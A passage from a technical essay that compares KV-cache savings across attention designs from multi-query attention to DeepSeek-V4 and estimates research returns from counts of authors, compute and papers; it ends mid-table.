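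Almost all of the remaining cache is in the CSA layers. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) gives sizes for a 43-layer V4 model serving 32 requests of 64,000 tokens each. The 21 CSA layers take up 14.1 GB, including the indexer's keys, while the HCA layers and all the sliding windows together take up about 0.5 GB. The paper's system keeps the 14.1 GB in the host computer's main memory, which is slower but more plentiful than the accelerator's.

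At a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro also needs only 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token. This figure covers the whole model, and V4-Pro uses more parameters per token than V3.2 (49 billion compared with 37 billion), so the arithmetic for attention must have fallen further. However, DeepSeek counts operations in 8-bit equivalents, so some of the decline may come from lower precision in the indexer.

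### The missing quality test

Merging discards information. If a name and three unimportant words share an entry, the model can no longer look up the name separately. Whether this matters depends on how well the learned weights preserve what later queries will need.

DeepSeek compared its models before their final training stages. V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks with less than half as many parameters. On LongBench-V2, a newer test with long texts, V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. V4-Flash did worse in some areas, including one programming test (56.8 against 63.9).

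These scores do not isolate the effect of merging on quality, because DeepSeek also improved its training data, changed the algorithm that updates the weights and added new connections between layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, likewise notes that V4's efficiency figures describe the whole model, not the separate contribution of CSA or HCA.

Hugging Face reports that on MRCR, a test of retrieving one of eight similar passages from a long conversation, V4-Pro scored at least 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and 0.59 at a million. Merging may have contributed to this decline, but models with full attention can also get worse as texts get longer, and there is no version of V4 that keeps all its tokens for comparison.

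A proper test would be to train the same model on the same data several times, with groups of one, four and 128 tokens. DeepSeek's published evaluations compare only complete models. DeepSeek reports that many components of V4 had passed preliminary validation, which suggests that it ran smaller experiments, but it does not give their results. It acknowledges that it kept many of these components to reduce risk, and plans to find out which are essential.

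*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a 40-layer model in which all but the first two layers use a revised version of CSA.

V4 is the only sparse design here that clearly reduces the stored size of the cache, but it also has the weakest evidence on quality. In testing whether savings are running out, its 8.7-fold reduction over V3.2 is therefore an upper estimate of the saving at constant quality, because better data or more training may have made up for some of the quality lost to merging.

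## Putting the savings on one scale

The published savings are measured against different baselines. Shazeer compared multi-query attention (MQA) with a model that had eight heads per layer. Yuan and colleagues compared Native Sparse Attention (NSA) with grouped-query attention (GQA) that had four sets of keys and values. DeepSeek compares V4 with GQA that has eight sets (GQA-8) and with its own V3.2. To make the figures comparable, we can apply every design to the same reference layer, with 64 heads of 128 numbers each, and store every number at 16 bits.

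### Stored size and reads for one layer

*Grouped Value Attention* (2026) lists the usual formulas for the number of values stored per token. By these formulas, the reference layer stores 16,384 numbers per token with ordinary attention, 2,048 with GQA-8 and 256 with MQA. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores 576, regardless of the number of heads. This last figure holds only if DeepSeek-V3's compressed vector, which serves 128 heads, would suit a layer with 64.

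The figure for V4 is an average, because the model has two kinds of layers. A layer with Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) stores 160 numbers per token, and one with Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) stores 4. V4-Pro has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers, which average 80.7 numbers per token. V4-Flash has a slightly different mix and averages 80.0.

DeepSeek's own figure is lower because V4 uses fewer bits. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each entry stores the 64 numbers that encode position at 16 bits and the other 448 at 8 bits, so it takes up as much memory as 288 numbers at 16 bits. With indexer keys at 4 bits, the average falls to 40.5, or 1.98% of GQA-8's 2,048, which agrees with DeepSeek's claim of about 2%.

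Designs with full attention read everything they store. The others read the following at each step:

- NSA, on top of GQA-8, reads one compressed entry for every 16 tokens, plus 1,536 tokens in full.
- V3.2, on top of MLA, reads an indexer key of 128 numbers for every token and the latent vectors of 2,048 tokens. At 65,536 tokens, that is 65,536 × 128 + 2,048 × 576, or about 9.6 million numbers.
- V4-Pro's CSA layers read all the indexer keys, 1,024 merged entries and the latest 128 tokens. Its HCA layers read all their merged entries and the latest 128 tokens.

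The table gives reads in millions of numbers per layer.

| Design | Stored per token | Reads at 8,192 tokens | At 65,536 | At 1,048,576 | Quality | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 16,384 | 134 | 1,074 | 17,180 | Baseline | – |
| MQA | 256 | 2.1 | 16.8 | 268 | Usually slightly worse | Measured by several teams |
| GQA-8 | 2,048 | 16.8 | 134 | 2,147 | About equal | Measured by several teams |
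| MLA | 576 | 4.7 | 37.7 | 604 | About equal to GQA | Measured by outside teams on small models |
| NSA on GQA-8 | 2,176 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 137 | At least equal to GQA | Measured by the developer on one pair of models |
| V3.2 | 704 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 135 | No large loss | Measured, but after extra training |
| V4-Pro, 16 bits | 80.7 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 19 | Effect of merging unknown | Developer's scores for the whole model |
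| V4-Pro, own precision | 40.5 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 5.5 | Same | Same |

All the sizes and reads are calculated from the models' dimensions, and the evidence differs most in the last column. The reads at a million tokens are also extrapolated for every design except V4. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on sequences of 128,000 tokens, and Yuan and colleagues tested NSA up to 64,000.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says MLA performs better than ordinary attention, a stronger claim than those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the outside comparisons.

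### Doublings per step and per year

Among designs that roughly keep the baseline's quality, GQA-8 cuts stored size by a factor of 8, and MLA cuts it by a further factor of 3.6. V4 then cuts it by a further factor of 14.2 at its own precision, or 3.8 doublings. At equal precision the factor is 7.1, or 2.8 doublings. Lower precision therefore contributes a factor of 2, which is one doubling, or about a quarter of V4's total.

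V4's saving also depends on its mix of layers. If every layer used CSA, the model would store 160 numbers per token and save 1.8 doublings over MLA. Using HCA in about half the layers adds the remaining doubling.

The next table includes V3.2 because it matters for reads. It uses equal precision and measures reads at 65,536 tokens.

| Step | Period | Stored size: doublings | Per year | Reads: doublings | Per year |
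|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention to GQA-8 | June 2017 – May 2023 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.5 |
| GQA-8 to MLA | May 2023 – May 2024 | 1.83 | 1.8 | 1.83 | 1.8 |
| MLA to V3.2 | May 2024 – September 2025 | −0.29 | −0.2 | 1.98 | 1.5 |
| V3.2 to V4-Pro | September 2025 – April 2026 | 3.12 | 5.4 | 2.69 | 4.6 |

Stored size fell by a factor of 203 in almost nine years, or about 0.9 doublings a year. The rates in the last row are high partly because they are calculated over only seven months. DeepSeek must have started work on V4's attention before it released V3.2, but the start date is not public. For stored size, it makes more sense to measure from MLA to V4, because V3.2 was never meant to shrink the cache. That gives 2.8 doublings in 23 months, or 1.5 a year.

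### How the end date changes the verdict

If an economist had run the test in December 2025, when DeepSeek released the final version of V3.2, progress in reducing stored size would have appeared to stop after MLA. In those 19 months, none of DeepSeek's designs had stored less per token, and the rival designs either stored about as much as MLA or had higher perplexity. The economist might reasonably have concluded that the easy savings were gone.

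Four months later, V4 would have changed that conclusion by raising the yearly rate since MLA from zero to 1.5 doublings, three times the rate before 2023. A study of Stockfish ending in 2019 would have had the same problem.

Reads per step fell sharply in 2025. At 65,536 tokens, V3.2 read 3.9 times less per step than MLA. The factor would be 7.0 if the indexer keys used 8 bits and everything else stayed at 16. Together AI's *Serving DeepSeek-V4* draws the same distinction between V3.2, which reads less, and V4, which also stores less.

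The yearly rate also depends on which dates are used. Few people were trying to shrink the cache before Shazeer's paper in November 2019, so the count could start then instead of in June 2017. GQA could be dated to early 2022, when AlphaCode used it, or to 2023, when Ainslie and colleagues measured its effects. The table shows doublings of stored size per year.

| Choice | Up to GQA-8 | GQA-8 to MLA | MLA to V4 |
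|---|---|---|---|
| Start in 2017, GQA in 2023 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Start in 2019, GQA in 2023 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Start in 2017, GQA in 2022 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Start in 2019, GQA in 2022 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Start in 2017, GQA in 2023, counting V4's lower precision | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

V4 doesn't have the slowest pace in any of these rows, which is some evidence against a slowdown. But whether progress slowed between MLA and V4 depends on which date is used for GQA and whether savings from lower precision count. They probably shouldn't, because GQA-8 and MLA can also store their caches at 8 bits.

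The lack of a quality test for V4 is a bigger problem. If only one of its 2.8 doublings were possible at equal quality, the pace after MLA would be about 0.5 doublings a year, as slow as before GQA.

Ignoring MQA's loss of quality would reverse this result. MQA stores less than half as much as MLA, and nothing in the table stores less than MQA until V4, more than six years later. On size alone, there were six doublings between June 2017 and November 2019, or 2.5 a year, but only 1.7 from then until April 2026, or about 0.3 a year. That slowdown would look like fishing out, but it would depend on treating a small difference in quality as zero.

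### Short contexts

Sparse attention saves much less on short texts. At 8,192 tokens, MLA reads only 2.1 times as much as V3.2, and MQA reads slightly less than V3.2. Below about 2,600 tokens, V3.2 reads more than MLA. With 2,048 tokens or fewer, it selects all of them, so it reads everything MLA does plus 22% more for the indexer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a separate mode for processing short prompts, which imitates sparse attention using ordinary attention with a mask because that is more efficient.

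At 8,192 tokens, V4 reads 4.8 times less than V3.2, mainly because it merges tokens and selects fewer entries. It stores about 89 numbers per token, including 8 for the latest 128 tokens, which it keeps unmerged. That share would be smaller if it were spread over a longer text.

The cache hardly matters for a single short request. With MLA, the cache for 8,192 tokens takes up 0.58 GB in a 61-layer model. V3.2 uses 37 billion parameters per token, or 37 GB at 8 bits each. Even removing the cache would cut the data read from memory per token by less than 2%. The cache matters more in large batches.

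Measured times can also change much less than cache size. In Ainslie and colleagues' experiment, where inputs had at most 2,048 tokens, going from GQA-8 to MQA shrank the cache by three doublings (a factor of eight) but reduced the time per sample by only 0.2 doublings.

A series based on speed for short texts would therefore show a large gain from sharing keys and values, and very little gain after that. At 65,536 tokens, however, the calculated reads fall by a factor of 25 from MLA to V4.

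### Several chips and storage on disk

The order of the designs can also change when a model runs on several chips. If eight chips divide the heads of the reference layer, each needs a full copy of MLA's vectors but only an eighth of the GQA-8 cache, so moving from GQA-8 to MLA loses 1.2 doublings per chip instead of gaining 1.8. V4's heads also share their entries, so each chip would store all 80.7 numbers, and the saving per chip from GQA-8 to V4 would be 1.7 doublings, down from 4.7 on a single chip.

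*GQLA* finds a similar reversal with DeepSeek-V3.1's dimensions. On eight chips, its grouped form fits 1.8 times as many tokens into the same memory as the MLA form, although it stores more in total.

Giving each chip its own requests avoids the copies. vLLM's example eight-chip setup for V4-Pro does this, so the single-chip figures better reflect how operators are likely to run V4.

Stored size can mean something else again on disk. Services often keep the cache of a common opening, such as a long instruction, so that they don't have to process it again for each request. V4 can store its merged entries this way, but it also needs the unmerged entries of the latest 128 tokens in every layer, and a later request may continue from any point in the stored text. *DeepSeek-V4* gives three ways to handle this:

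- Store the unmerged entries of all tokens. The machine then has nothing to recompute, but it stores 512 more numbers per token and layer. The total is about 593, slightly more than MLA's 576.
- Store them only at regular intervals and recompute the tokens since the last one.
- Store none and recompute the unmerged entries from the merged ones and the most recent stretch of text.

V4 therefore needs extra computation to save storage on disk, but not to save accelerator memory, because a request only moves forward through its tokens and needs only the latest 128 unmerged.

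### Why the headline figures cannot be multiplied

The cache in the reference layer shrank by a factor of 203, or 7.7 doublings. Multiplying each design's published saving gives a much larger figure. GQA-8 cuts the cache by a factor of 8, *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* gives a factor of 57 for MLA, and DeepSeek's 2% for V4 means a factor of 50. The product is 22,800, or 14.5 doublings.

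| Published factor | What it includes |
|---|---|
| GQA-8: 8 | 8 from sharing keys and values |
| MLA: 57 | 8 from sharing, 2 from a baseline with 128 heads, 3.6 from MLA itself |
| V4: 50 | 3.6 from MLA, 7.1 from V4 itself, 2 from lower precision |

The product counts the savings from GQA-8 and MLA twice each, and also includes the larger baseline and the lower precision. Together these make it more than a hundred times too high. The mistake is even harder to see in percentages, because savings of 87.5%, 98.2% and 98% look like three similar achievements when the last two include most of the earlier savings.

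The same thing happens with reads. NSA's published factor of 11.6 at 65,536 tokens is correct for a model with grouped-query attention, but NSA reads only 3.3 times less than MLA, which already existed. The 11.6 can't be multiplied by MLA's 3.6, because NSA replaces MLA's compressed vectors with ordinary keys and values. When DeepSeek combined sparse attention with MLA in V3.2, reads at this length fell by a factor of 14 compared with GQA-8, about a third of the 41 that multiplying the two factors predicts.

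## Measuring research effort and computing the returns

Between 2017 and 2026 the stored cache halved 7.7 times. To tell whether the savings became harder to find, we need to know how much research each design took. Papers name their authors and usually describe their main experiments, but they rarely report how many months the work took, and they leave out most of the ideas that failed.

That leaves three rough measures of research effort, which give very different results: the number of authors, the computation used in the experiments, and the number of papers in the field.

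### Counting authors

Shazeer alone wrote the paper on multi-query attention (MQA). The grouped-query attention (GQA) paper has six authors and the Native Sparse Attention (NSA) paper has fifteen. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) and V4 appeared in reports signed by the whole company team. *DeepSeek-V4* lists about 270 people under research and engineering. Attention was only one part of their work, and the report doesn't identify which of them worked on it.

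Five months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* listed about 465 people under the same heading. Counting the people on these lists would make effort per design appear to rise by about 70%, even if the same few people had designed the attention both times.

The test needs a low and a high count. For the low count, I assume that 15 people worked on attention for each of MLA, DSA and V4, because that is the size of the NSA team. For the high count, I use 270 people for each, which is surely too many for MLA, since DeepSeek's team has been growing quickly. The six designs together total 67 names on the low count and 832 on the high count.

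Both counts include some people more than once. At least ten of the fifteen NSA authors, for example, are also on V4's author list. Counting them each time makes sense if each name stands for a period of work, but one author may have spent two years on a paper and another two weeks.

### Counting computation

A common rule puts the number of operations needed to train a model at

6 × parameters × training tokens

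A language model uses about two operations per parameter per token to compute its output, and training uses about four more to calculate how to change each parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared this rule with a full count of operations and found only small differences.

**Multi-query attention.** Shazeer trained eight translation models and six language models. Each translation model had 211 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps of 65,536 tokens. Each token passes through only half of the model, either the encoder or the decoder, so the rule gives 6 × 105.5 million × 6.55 billion, or 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per model. Each language model had 192 million parameters and trained on 8.9 billion tokens, which gives 1.0 × 10¹⁹ operations. All fourteen models took about 9.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

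The training times can be used to check the compute estimate. The translation models took about two hours each and the language models about three, on 32 cores (16 chips) of Google's TPUv3. Training all the models therefore took 34 hours, or 23 chip-days. At a peak of about 123 trillion operations per second per chip, the hardware could have done 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations in that time. The estimate implies that it ran at about 40% of its peak, which is plausible.

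**Grouped-query attention.** Ainslie and colleagues report about 600 TPUv3 chip-days for uptraining with 5% of the original training steps. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates this at 1.91 × 10²¹ operations, which corresponds to chips running at 30% of their peak. But Ainslie and colleagues test both MQA and GQA, and train each for up to 10% of the original steps. If the 600 chip-days cover only one design at 5%, the experiments on the largest model took four times as many operations, or 7.6 × 10²¹.

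**Multi-head latent attention (MLA).** Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it. His estimate for MLA is 1.56 × 10²³ operations, about 80 times his estimate for GQA.

**Native Sparse Attention.** Yuan and colleagues compared two models that each have 27 billion parameters but use only 3 billion for any one token. The rule uses the smaller number, since the larger would make the result nine times too high. With 270 billion tokens, each model took 4.9 × 10²¹ operations, and the pair took 9.7 × 10²¹.

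Here the rule leaves out a large part of the computation, the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another. In texts of 8,192 tokens, each token attends to 4,096 earlier ones on average. With 30 layers of 64 heads, full attention adds about 15 billion operations per token to the 18 billion that the rule gives. Including attention raises the total for the two models to about 1.55 × 10²² operations.

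**DeepSeek Sparse Attention.** The model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 943.7 billion tokens with sparse attention, which gives 2.1 × 10²³ operations. The warm-up on 2.1 billion tokens adds almost nothing. The true figure is higher because this estimate omits the arithmetic for attention and the indexer, which is substantial with sequences of 128,000 tokens.

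V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion and trained on 32 trillion. Training both took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That total produced two complete products, and DeepSeek has not published a separate figure for testing the attention design. My low estimate assumes that this testing took as much compute as it did for DSA.

| Design | Names on the paper | Operations, low | Operations, high |
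|---|---|---|---|
| MQA | 1 | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| GQA | 6 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 7.6 × 10²¹ |
| MLA | Company team | 1.56 × 10²³ | 1.56 × 10²³ |
| NSA | 15 | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 1.55 × 10²² |
| DSA | Company team | 2.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| V4 | About 270 | 2.1 × 10²³ (assumed) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

### Counting papers

Neither measure includes the many researchers whose designs never became part of the series. Counting all papers on the subject would at least include those who published.

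Reference lists suggest that the field has become much busier. In 2019, Shazeer cited three earlier works on attending to fewer positions, all from 2018. In the introduction to their 2025 paper, Yuan and colleagues cite nine works that delete or select parts of the cache, one from 2023 and eight from 2024. *LOCKS* (2026), which describes another way of choosing what to read from the cache, cites at least thirteen competing methods. We can't calculate a growth rate from these lists, because authors choose whom to cite and prefer recent competitors.

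A proper count needs a fixed search, which could take every preprint whose title or abstract contains "KV cache", "key-value cache", "multi-query attention", "grouped-query attention" or "sparse attention", remove those that aren't about Transformers, and sort the rest by the date of their first version. A search for "KV cache" alone would miss the first design in the series, because Shazeer's paper never uses the word "cache". The count would then start near zero in 2019 and exaggerate the growth in research effort since, making the returns look worse than they were.

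Even without a count of papers, we can calculate what different totals would imply for r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. The stored cache shrank by a factor of 203, so r is 1 if cumulative effort also grew 203-fold. It is 3 if effort grew about sixfold, because 5.9 × 5.9 × 5.9 is about 203. Suppose the search finds ten papers up to the end of 2019. Then r is below 1 if the total by April 2026 is more than 2,030, and above 3 if it is less than 59. A total of a few hundred, which would not be surprising for this field, would put r between 1 and 3.

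These thresholds hold for any measure of effort. A rough estimate is sometimes enough, since counts of 300 and 600 papers would both put r between 1 and 2.

### Finding an idea and proving it

Proving DSA took about 110 times as many operations as proving GQA (see the table above). DeepSeek tested its idea on a much larger model, where even a trivial change would have taken a lot of compute to test, so the ratio doesn't mean that DSA was 110 times as hard to find.

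Both tests added a similar share to the model's original training. GQA took another 5% of the original steps. DSA took 946 billion tokens, about 6% of the 14.8 trillion that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives for training the model from which V3.2 descends.

These figures also depend heavily on the size of the product, as V4.1-Flash shows. It was trained on 45 trillion tokens and uses 16 billion parameters per token when it generates text, which gives 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half the operations for V4-Pro, although V4.1-Flash's attention came later and stores less.

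Some improvements still need hardly any training. Barnett found that 9 of the 36 innovations he studied took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of computing exactly the same result. Limiting operations to the number used to train GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, would have ruled out only about half of the 36.

But testing a design in large models may be part of the research. MQA seemed to lose almost no quality in Shazeer's experiments, and its instability on long inputs appeared only when other researchers trained other models. MLA's lead over GQA shrank or disappeared in some of the larger comparisons. If small experiments can't show whether a design works in a large model, a developer who has run only small experiments doesn't yet know whether the design saves anything.

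Counting only the first paper also understates the computation used. Meta's comparison of three 30-billion-parameter models took 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations for every billion training tokens, so it passed Barnett's figure for GQA after fewer than four billion tokens, too few for a useful comparison of models that size. Barnett says that his estimates leave out such follow-up work, as well as failed experiments and the earlier research on which each idea builds. He therefore treats them as a lower bound on the computation researchers used, but the ideas could have required less than he estimates, because researchers with less computing power might have managed with smaller experiments.

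Which view is right depends on the question being asked. If we want to know whether good ideas are becoming rarer, the growing effort needed to prove that an idea works is mostly irrelevant. It matters a lot for forecasts of automated research, because AI systems that produce ideas faster would still have to wait for the training runs that test them.

### Savings per unit of effort

We can use these counts to calculate how many doublings of stored size each step achieved per unit of effort. We again count MQA and GQA as one step, and we include NSA and DSA in the last step because V4 builds on sparse attention.

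| Step | Doublings | Per author, low and high count | Per 10²¹ operations, low and high count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design to GQA-8 | 3.00 | 0.43 and 0.43 | 1.5 and 0.39 |
| GQA-8 to MLA | 1.83 | 0.12 and 0.007 | 0.012 and 0.012 |
| MLA to V4 | 2.83 | 0.063 and 0.005 | 0.007 and 0.0002 |

Productivity falls at every step, on both measures and both counts. For operations, the drop is too large for any reasonable correction to reverse. Even with the high count for GQA, MLA saved 33 times less per operation than GQA. But model growth also distorts the operations measure most.

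The result for authors is less certain. Productivity fell from the first step to the second unless four or fewer people developed MLA, which seems unlikely but possible. The first step may also have taken more than seven people, since other teams came up with grouping too and another made MQA practical on large machines. If these teams and the original seven total more than 25 people, productivity no longer falls from the first step to the second on the low count.

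The fall in returns from MLA to V4 depends on counting the same researchers three times, once each for NSA, DSA and V4's attention. If one team of 15 produced all three, it achieved 0.19 doublings per person, more than the 0.12 for MLA. But counting the team once probably understates its effort, because it presumably spent longer on three designs than it would have on one.

### Computing r

Calculating r requires a starting stock of research effort above zero, because any growth from zero is an infinite number of doublings. The stock represents the relevant research already done by 2017, and nobody knows how large it was.

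When effort is measured in authors, a natural starting stock is eight, the number of people who wrote the original Transformer paper. On the low count, cumulative effort then grows from 8 to 75, a factor of 9.4 or 3.2 doublings. Dividing 7.7 by 3.2 gives r = 2.4. A starting stock of one person would give r = 1.3, and a stock of 50 would give 6.3.

The starting stock of computation is 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, Barnett's estimate for the experiments in the Transformer paper. The table also shows the result for a stock a hundred times as large, which would allow for earlier work on attention and unreported experiments. The last column uses reads per step at 65,536 tokens, which halved 9.5 times.

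| Effort | Starting stock | Growth of cumulative effort | r, stored size | r, reads per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, low count | 1 | 68-fold | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Same | 8 | 9.4-fold | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Same | 50 | 2.3-fold | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Authors, high count | 1 | 833-fold | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Same | 8 | 105-fold | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Same | 50 | 18-fold | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Operations, low count | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 14,700-fold | 0.55 | 0.69 |
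| Same | 4 × 10²¹ | 148-fold | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Operations, high count | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 315,000-fold | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Same | 4 × 10²¹ | 3,150-fold | 0.66 | 0.82 |

For stored size, r ranges from 0.42 to 6.3, a factor of 15. The savings are the same in every row, so the spread comes entirely from how we count effort and which starting point we choose. Under the test's thresholds, the result counts as neither above nor below 1.

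Dividing growth rates instead removes the need for a starting stock. Barnett found that the computation used to develop each innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), or 1.3 doublings, excluding innovations that needed hardly any. Since Shazeer's paper in November 2019, stored size has improved by about 1.2 doublings a year. Dividing this by Barnett's rate gives r = 0.9, or 0.7 to 1.3 across Barnett's interval. If we start in June 2017 instead, r is 0.65. These values would be lower if the number of innovations that researchers pursue each year is also growing, because Barnett's rate measures computation per innovation.

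We can also compare people and computation by expressing both in money. *DeepSeek-V3.2* assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800 chip. If the chip runs at 40% of the 990 trillion operations per second given earlier for the H100, the training for DSA cost about $300,000. At the same prices, all of Shazeer's models would cost about $130, GQA's single run about $2,700 and the two NSA models about $14,000. V4's complete training would cost about $17 million.

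If each name on a paper represents $100,000 of salary, which is a guess, salaries make up almost 90% of the total cost on the low counts, and r is 2.3 with the eight Transformer authors as the starting stock. On the high counts, r is 1.1. Both values are nearly the same as when only authors are counted. Even if the unreported experiments cost nine times as much as the reported ones, r on the low counts falls only to 1.8. So if money is the right unit, the huge growth in operations matters much less than it seems, and the main uncertainty is how many people at DeepSeek worked on attention.

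I find the money measure the most sensible of these because it is closest to how Bloom and colleagues measured research effort. But it doesn't narrow the estimate of r enough to tell whether r is above 1.

### Why there is no usable confidence interval

A confidence interval would describe how far chance could have moved the result, which a range of estimates from different assumptions doesn't do. We can try to calculate one by treating each step as a separate measurement of r. With the low author count and a starting stock of eight, the three steps give 3.3, 1.8 and 2.1, which average 2.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 4.4. It extends 4.3 standard errors to either side of the average because three measurements give so little information about their spread.

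With the low count of operations, r is 0.5, 0.3 and 1.5 for the three steps, and the interval runs from −0.8 to 2.4. A negative r would mean that research made the cache larger.

Even these wide intervals are too narrow. The calculation assumes we know the effort exactly, although the low counts are based partly on guesses. It also assumes the steps are independent, but V4 contains a version of DSA, and many people worked on both. Splitting the series into four or five steps would not help much, since the extra points would come from the same few papers and the same guesses.

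Including the next design in the series, V4.1-Flash, hardly changes the result. It stores 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's figure, which amounts to two doublings in efficiency. Roughly one of these comes from storing the cache at 4 bits instead of mostly at 8, which leaves one at equal precision. Adding that doubling and 15 more people raises r from 2.4 to 2.5. On the high count, which adds 465 people, r rises from 1.1 to 1.2.

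### Code written by AI

Several of these designs needed special GPU programs, called kernels, to run fast. Writing kernels takes skilled engineers a lot of time, though AI agents can now do part of the work.

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma et al., 2026) describes an entry to a 2026 contest for AI-written kernels. Two of the contest's five tasks were the two parts of DSA, the indexer and the attention over selected tokens. Five engineers at the Chinese company Baidu built the tests, collected reference code and changed direction when progress stopped, while the agents wrote and revised the kernels. The team also ran an automated search without this guidance.

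| Task | Speedup with human guidance | Speedup from automated search |
|---|---|---|
| DSA attention | 29.7 | 14.5 |
| DSA indexer | 18.1 | 3.8 |

The speedups are relative to kernels that the contest organisers supplied. Measured in doublings of speed, the automated search achieved 3.9 of the 4.9 doublings for attention after 29 rounds of testing, and 1.9 of the 4.2 for the indexer after 20 rounds. It did worse on the other three tasks, where one of its kernels was barely faster than the supplied one and two were slower.

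A 30-fold speedup also depends on how slow the starting point was. On the task where the supplied kernel was already good, the guided agents gained only 12%. After submitting, the team found that its indexer kernel could fail in rare borderline cases. The three random trials per test had not reliably caught these failures, so people still had to find and check such errors.

These kernels reduce the human work needed to turn a design into a fast program, but not the size of the cache or the amount the model has to read. Counting authors would therefore show less research effort. Suppose V4's 2.8 doublings would have taken 15 people, or 0.19 doublings per person. If five people produced them with agents that replaced the other ten, the figure would be 0.57, higher than the 0.43 for GQA. Productivity would seem to have recovered even though the idea was no easier to find.

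One solution is to count the agents' work as computation. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so an agent built on a model the size of V4-Pro needs about 10²⁰ operations to process a billion tokens. That is as much as Shazeer used for all fourteen of his models, but only 0.05% of what it took to train DSA. Counting agents' work only as operations therefore makes it look almost negligible next to the training runs, even if agents replaced most of the engineers.

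There is a case for leaving them out of the count. Better tools have always saved researchers time, and nobody counts a compiler as a researcher. DeepSeek wrote many of V4's kernels in TileLang, a programming language designed to speed up kernel writing, and no count of effort includes TileLang either. If the question is how much human work a saving takes, then a tool that reduces that work has made the saving easier to achieve.

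Forecasts of automated research, however, need to count the agents' work as research effort, because the runaway case in Jones's equation depends on AI systems supplying that effort. If only human work counted, r would rise simply because machines had replaced people. The best unit is probably the number of hours a skilled engineer would have needed for the same work, with the agents' operations recorded separately. Those hours will be hard to estimate once engineers no longer write such kernels by hand, so developers would need to time some comparable tasks while people still do them.

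## What a list of successful designs leaves out

The estimates of r are all based on designs that made the list because they worked. The list omits designs that failed and savings that worked but developed alongside the main series.

Failed designs add effort without adding savings. They don't bias r if their share of the work has stayed constant. If there were nine failures for every success in both 2017 and 2026, true effort was ten times the count of successful designs in both years, so effort and the count grew by the same factor. But if failures' share has risen, true effort grew faster than the count, and r is too high.

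In the low count of authors, effort grew from 8 people to 75, which gave r = 2.4. For r to fall to 1, effort would have to grow to 1,624 people, so the count would have to miss 23 researchers for each of the 67 it added. A few hundred papers with five authors each would include that many people, although a count that broad should also start from more than eight.

| What the list omits | Effect on the test |
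|---|---|
| Failures, if they have become more common | r is too high, which can hide fishing out |
| Failures, if their share has stayed constant | None on r |
| Recent savings that multiply with the main series | r is too low, which can look like fishing out |
| Rival designs that remove the same redundancy | r is too high if this work has grown faster than the counted effort |
| Savings in use before anyone published them | Late progress looks too fast, which can hide a slowdown |

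### Savings outside the main series

The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) alone cites more than a dozen designs outside the series that skip, merge or replace cache entries. Whether their savings add to the total depends on what they reduce. The size of a cache is the product of four factors: the number of layers that keep one, the tokens each layer keeps, the values stored per token, and the bits per value. Reductions in different factors multiply to shrink the cache, but the losses in quality may also add up.

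**Lower precision** stores each number in fewer bits. With 8 bits instead of 16, the model scales each number and rounds it to one of 256 levels. Even 4-bit storage barely affected quality in Ji and colleagues' test. This saving multiplies with the savings from every design in the series, and V4 already uses it. But lower precision needs suitable software. Colfax Research describes code for the chatbot company Character.AI that converts 8-bit values back to a higher precision while the chip computes attention.

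**Discarding tokens** shortens the cache but is risky, as H2O's low LongBench score shows. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the common programs for running language models have not widely adopted such methods. Some methods delete different numbers of tokens in different heads and layers. The programs require every part of the cache to have the same length, so they must hide the deleted entries instead of freeing their memory. Other methods choose which tokens to keep based on one question, so the shortened cache is hard to reuse for the next.

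Li, McLeish and colleagues instead trained a small model that turns every 4, 8 or 16 tokens into one vector for a larger model to read. When they used it to compress the larger model's own reasoning on a mathematics test, peak cache use fell by a factor of up to 7.9 with almost no loss of accuracy. This method competes with V4's merging because both exploit redundancy between neighbouring tokens.

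**Sharing between layers** lets several layers use one set of keys and values. In *MLKV*, Zuhri, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) converted a 12-layer model with 160 million parameters to several designs. They kept the parameter counts nearly equal and trained each version on the same data.

| Design | Sets of keys and values in the whole model | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention (original model) | 144 | 52.8% |
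| GQA | 48 | 50.2% |
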